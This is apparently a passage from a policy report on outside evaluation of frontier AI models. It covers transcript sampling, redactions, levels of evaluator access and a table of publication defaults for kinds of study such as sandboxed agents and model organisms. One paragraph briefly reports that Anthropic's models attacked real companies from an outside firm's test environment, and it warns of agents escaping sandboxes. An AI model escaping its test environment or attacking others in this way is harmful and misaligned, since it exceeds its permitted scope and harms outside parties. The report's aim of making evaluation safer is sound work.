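None of this shows that OpenAI hid anything embarrassing. The report is highly critical in places, and the company gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, invited them back twice and supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing, but did not pay them. To test whether they had the full record, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but that gaps in the transcripts left them with a little over 90% of it. Sampling messages like this is a good way to check a company's data without trusting the company.

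The conflict remains, because the organisation with the most to lose decided what the investigators could ask and what they could print. Some cuts are legitimate, since a report on a break-in could otherwise teach people how to repeat it. But protecting a trade secret is a different reason for a cut from preventing a security risk, and a company can easily use either to hide an awkward fact. A third party could read the full text and settle disputed cuts. A simpler remedy is to publish the subject of each cut and the reason for it, as happened here with the research model, so that readers know where the gaps are.

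### How much access should evaluators have?

Outside evaluators usually have far less to work with than those investigators had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days instead of weeks, and that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limits restrict research even when nobody forbids it. Evaluators with little time and weak tools may miss a dangerous ability, or mistake a lucky result for a real one because they have no time to repeat the test.

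One proposal sets out three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, they can send the model prompts and read its answers, with little other information. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to words, and receive substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the third, they can examine the model fully and train it further. The first level might suit a minor update, and the third might suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. Evaluators also need continued access to the same version, because nobody can replicate a test on a model the company has replaced.

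Wider access creates risks too, because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or ways past the safeguards, or use a version without safeguards to commit a crime. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with secure connections, usage logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms. That seems reasonable for leaks, but they wrote in January 2026, before Anthropic's models attacked real companies from an outside firm's test environment. Each additional evaluator that runs its own sandbox adds another place from which an agent might escape.

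Bringing evaluators inside the company would avoid some of that. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this at once and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators who work there every day could see much more than visitors with a list of seven questions, and could use the company's secured machines. They might also come to think like employees, and the company could still end the arrangement if they became a nuisance. Evaluators would be more independent if they could publish without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

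### A default for each kind of study

The table below gives a starting point for each of the five kinds of study and the facts that should lead a reviewer to depart from it. The table is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator or funder has adopted it as a standard.

| Kind of study | Default for the work | Default for publication | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | No limit | Publish results and sample questions, and share the full set and answer key with approved users | Stricter if the questions contain practical know-how that is hard to find; looser if everything in them is already public and nobody will reuse the test |
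| Agents in a sandbox | Closed network, checked before the first run, with live monitoring | Publish results, scoring rules and a description of the prompts; share exact prompts with approved users | Stricter if the agent needs the internet, the tasks may be impossible or the attack uses an unrepaired flaw; looser if the model is weak and the prompts are ordinary |
| Simulated societies and crises | No limit if the characters can only exchange recorded messages | Publish everything, including the scoring weights | Stricter if the characters have tools or can reach real people, or if the study produces a tested way to manipulate them |
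| Model organisms | The weakest model that shows the trait, with no outside connection | Publish the findings and general method, and keep the weights of capable models under managed access | Stricter if the trait would not arise by itself or the model is among the most capable; looser if the model is too weak to help or harm anybody |
| Design of molecules or genomes | No limit for harmless targets; independent review before training on human viruses or designing toxic agents | Publish harmless designs, and put hazardous ones and the tools that make them under managed access or withhold them | Stricter if the designs are easy to make or screening would miss them; looser if defenders need them to repair the screening |
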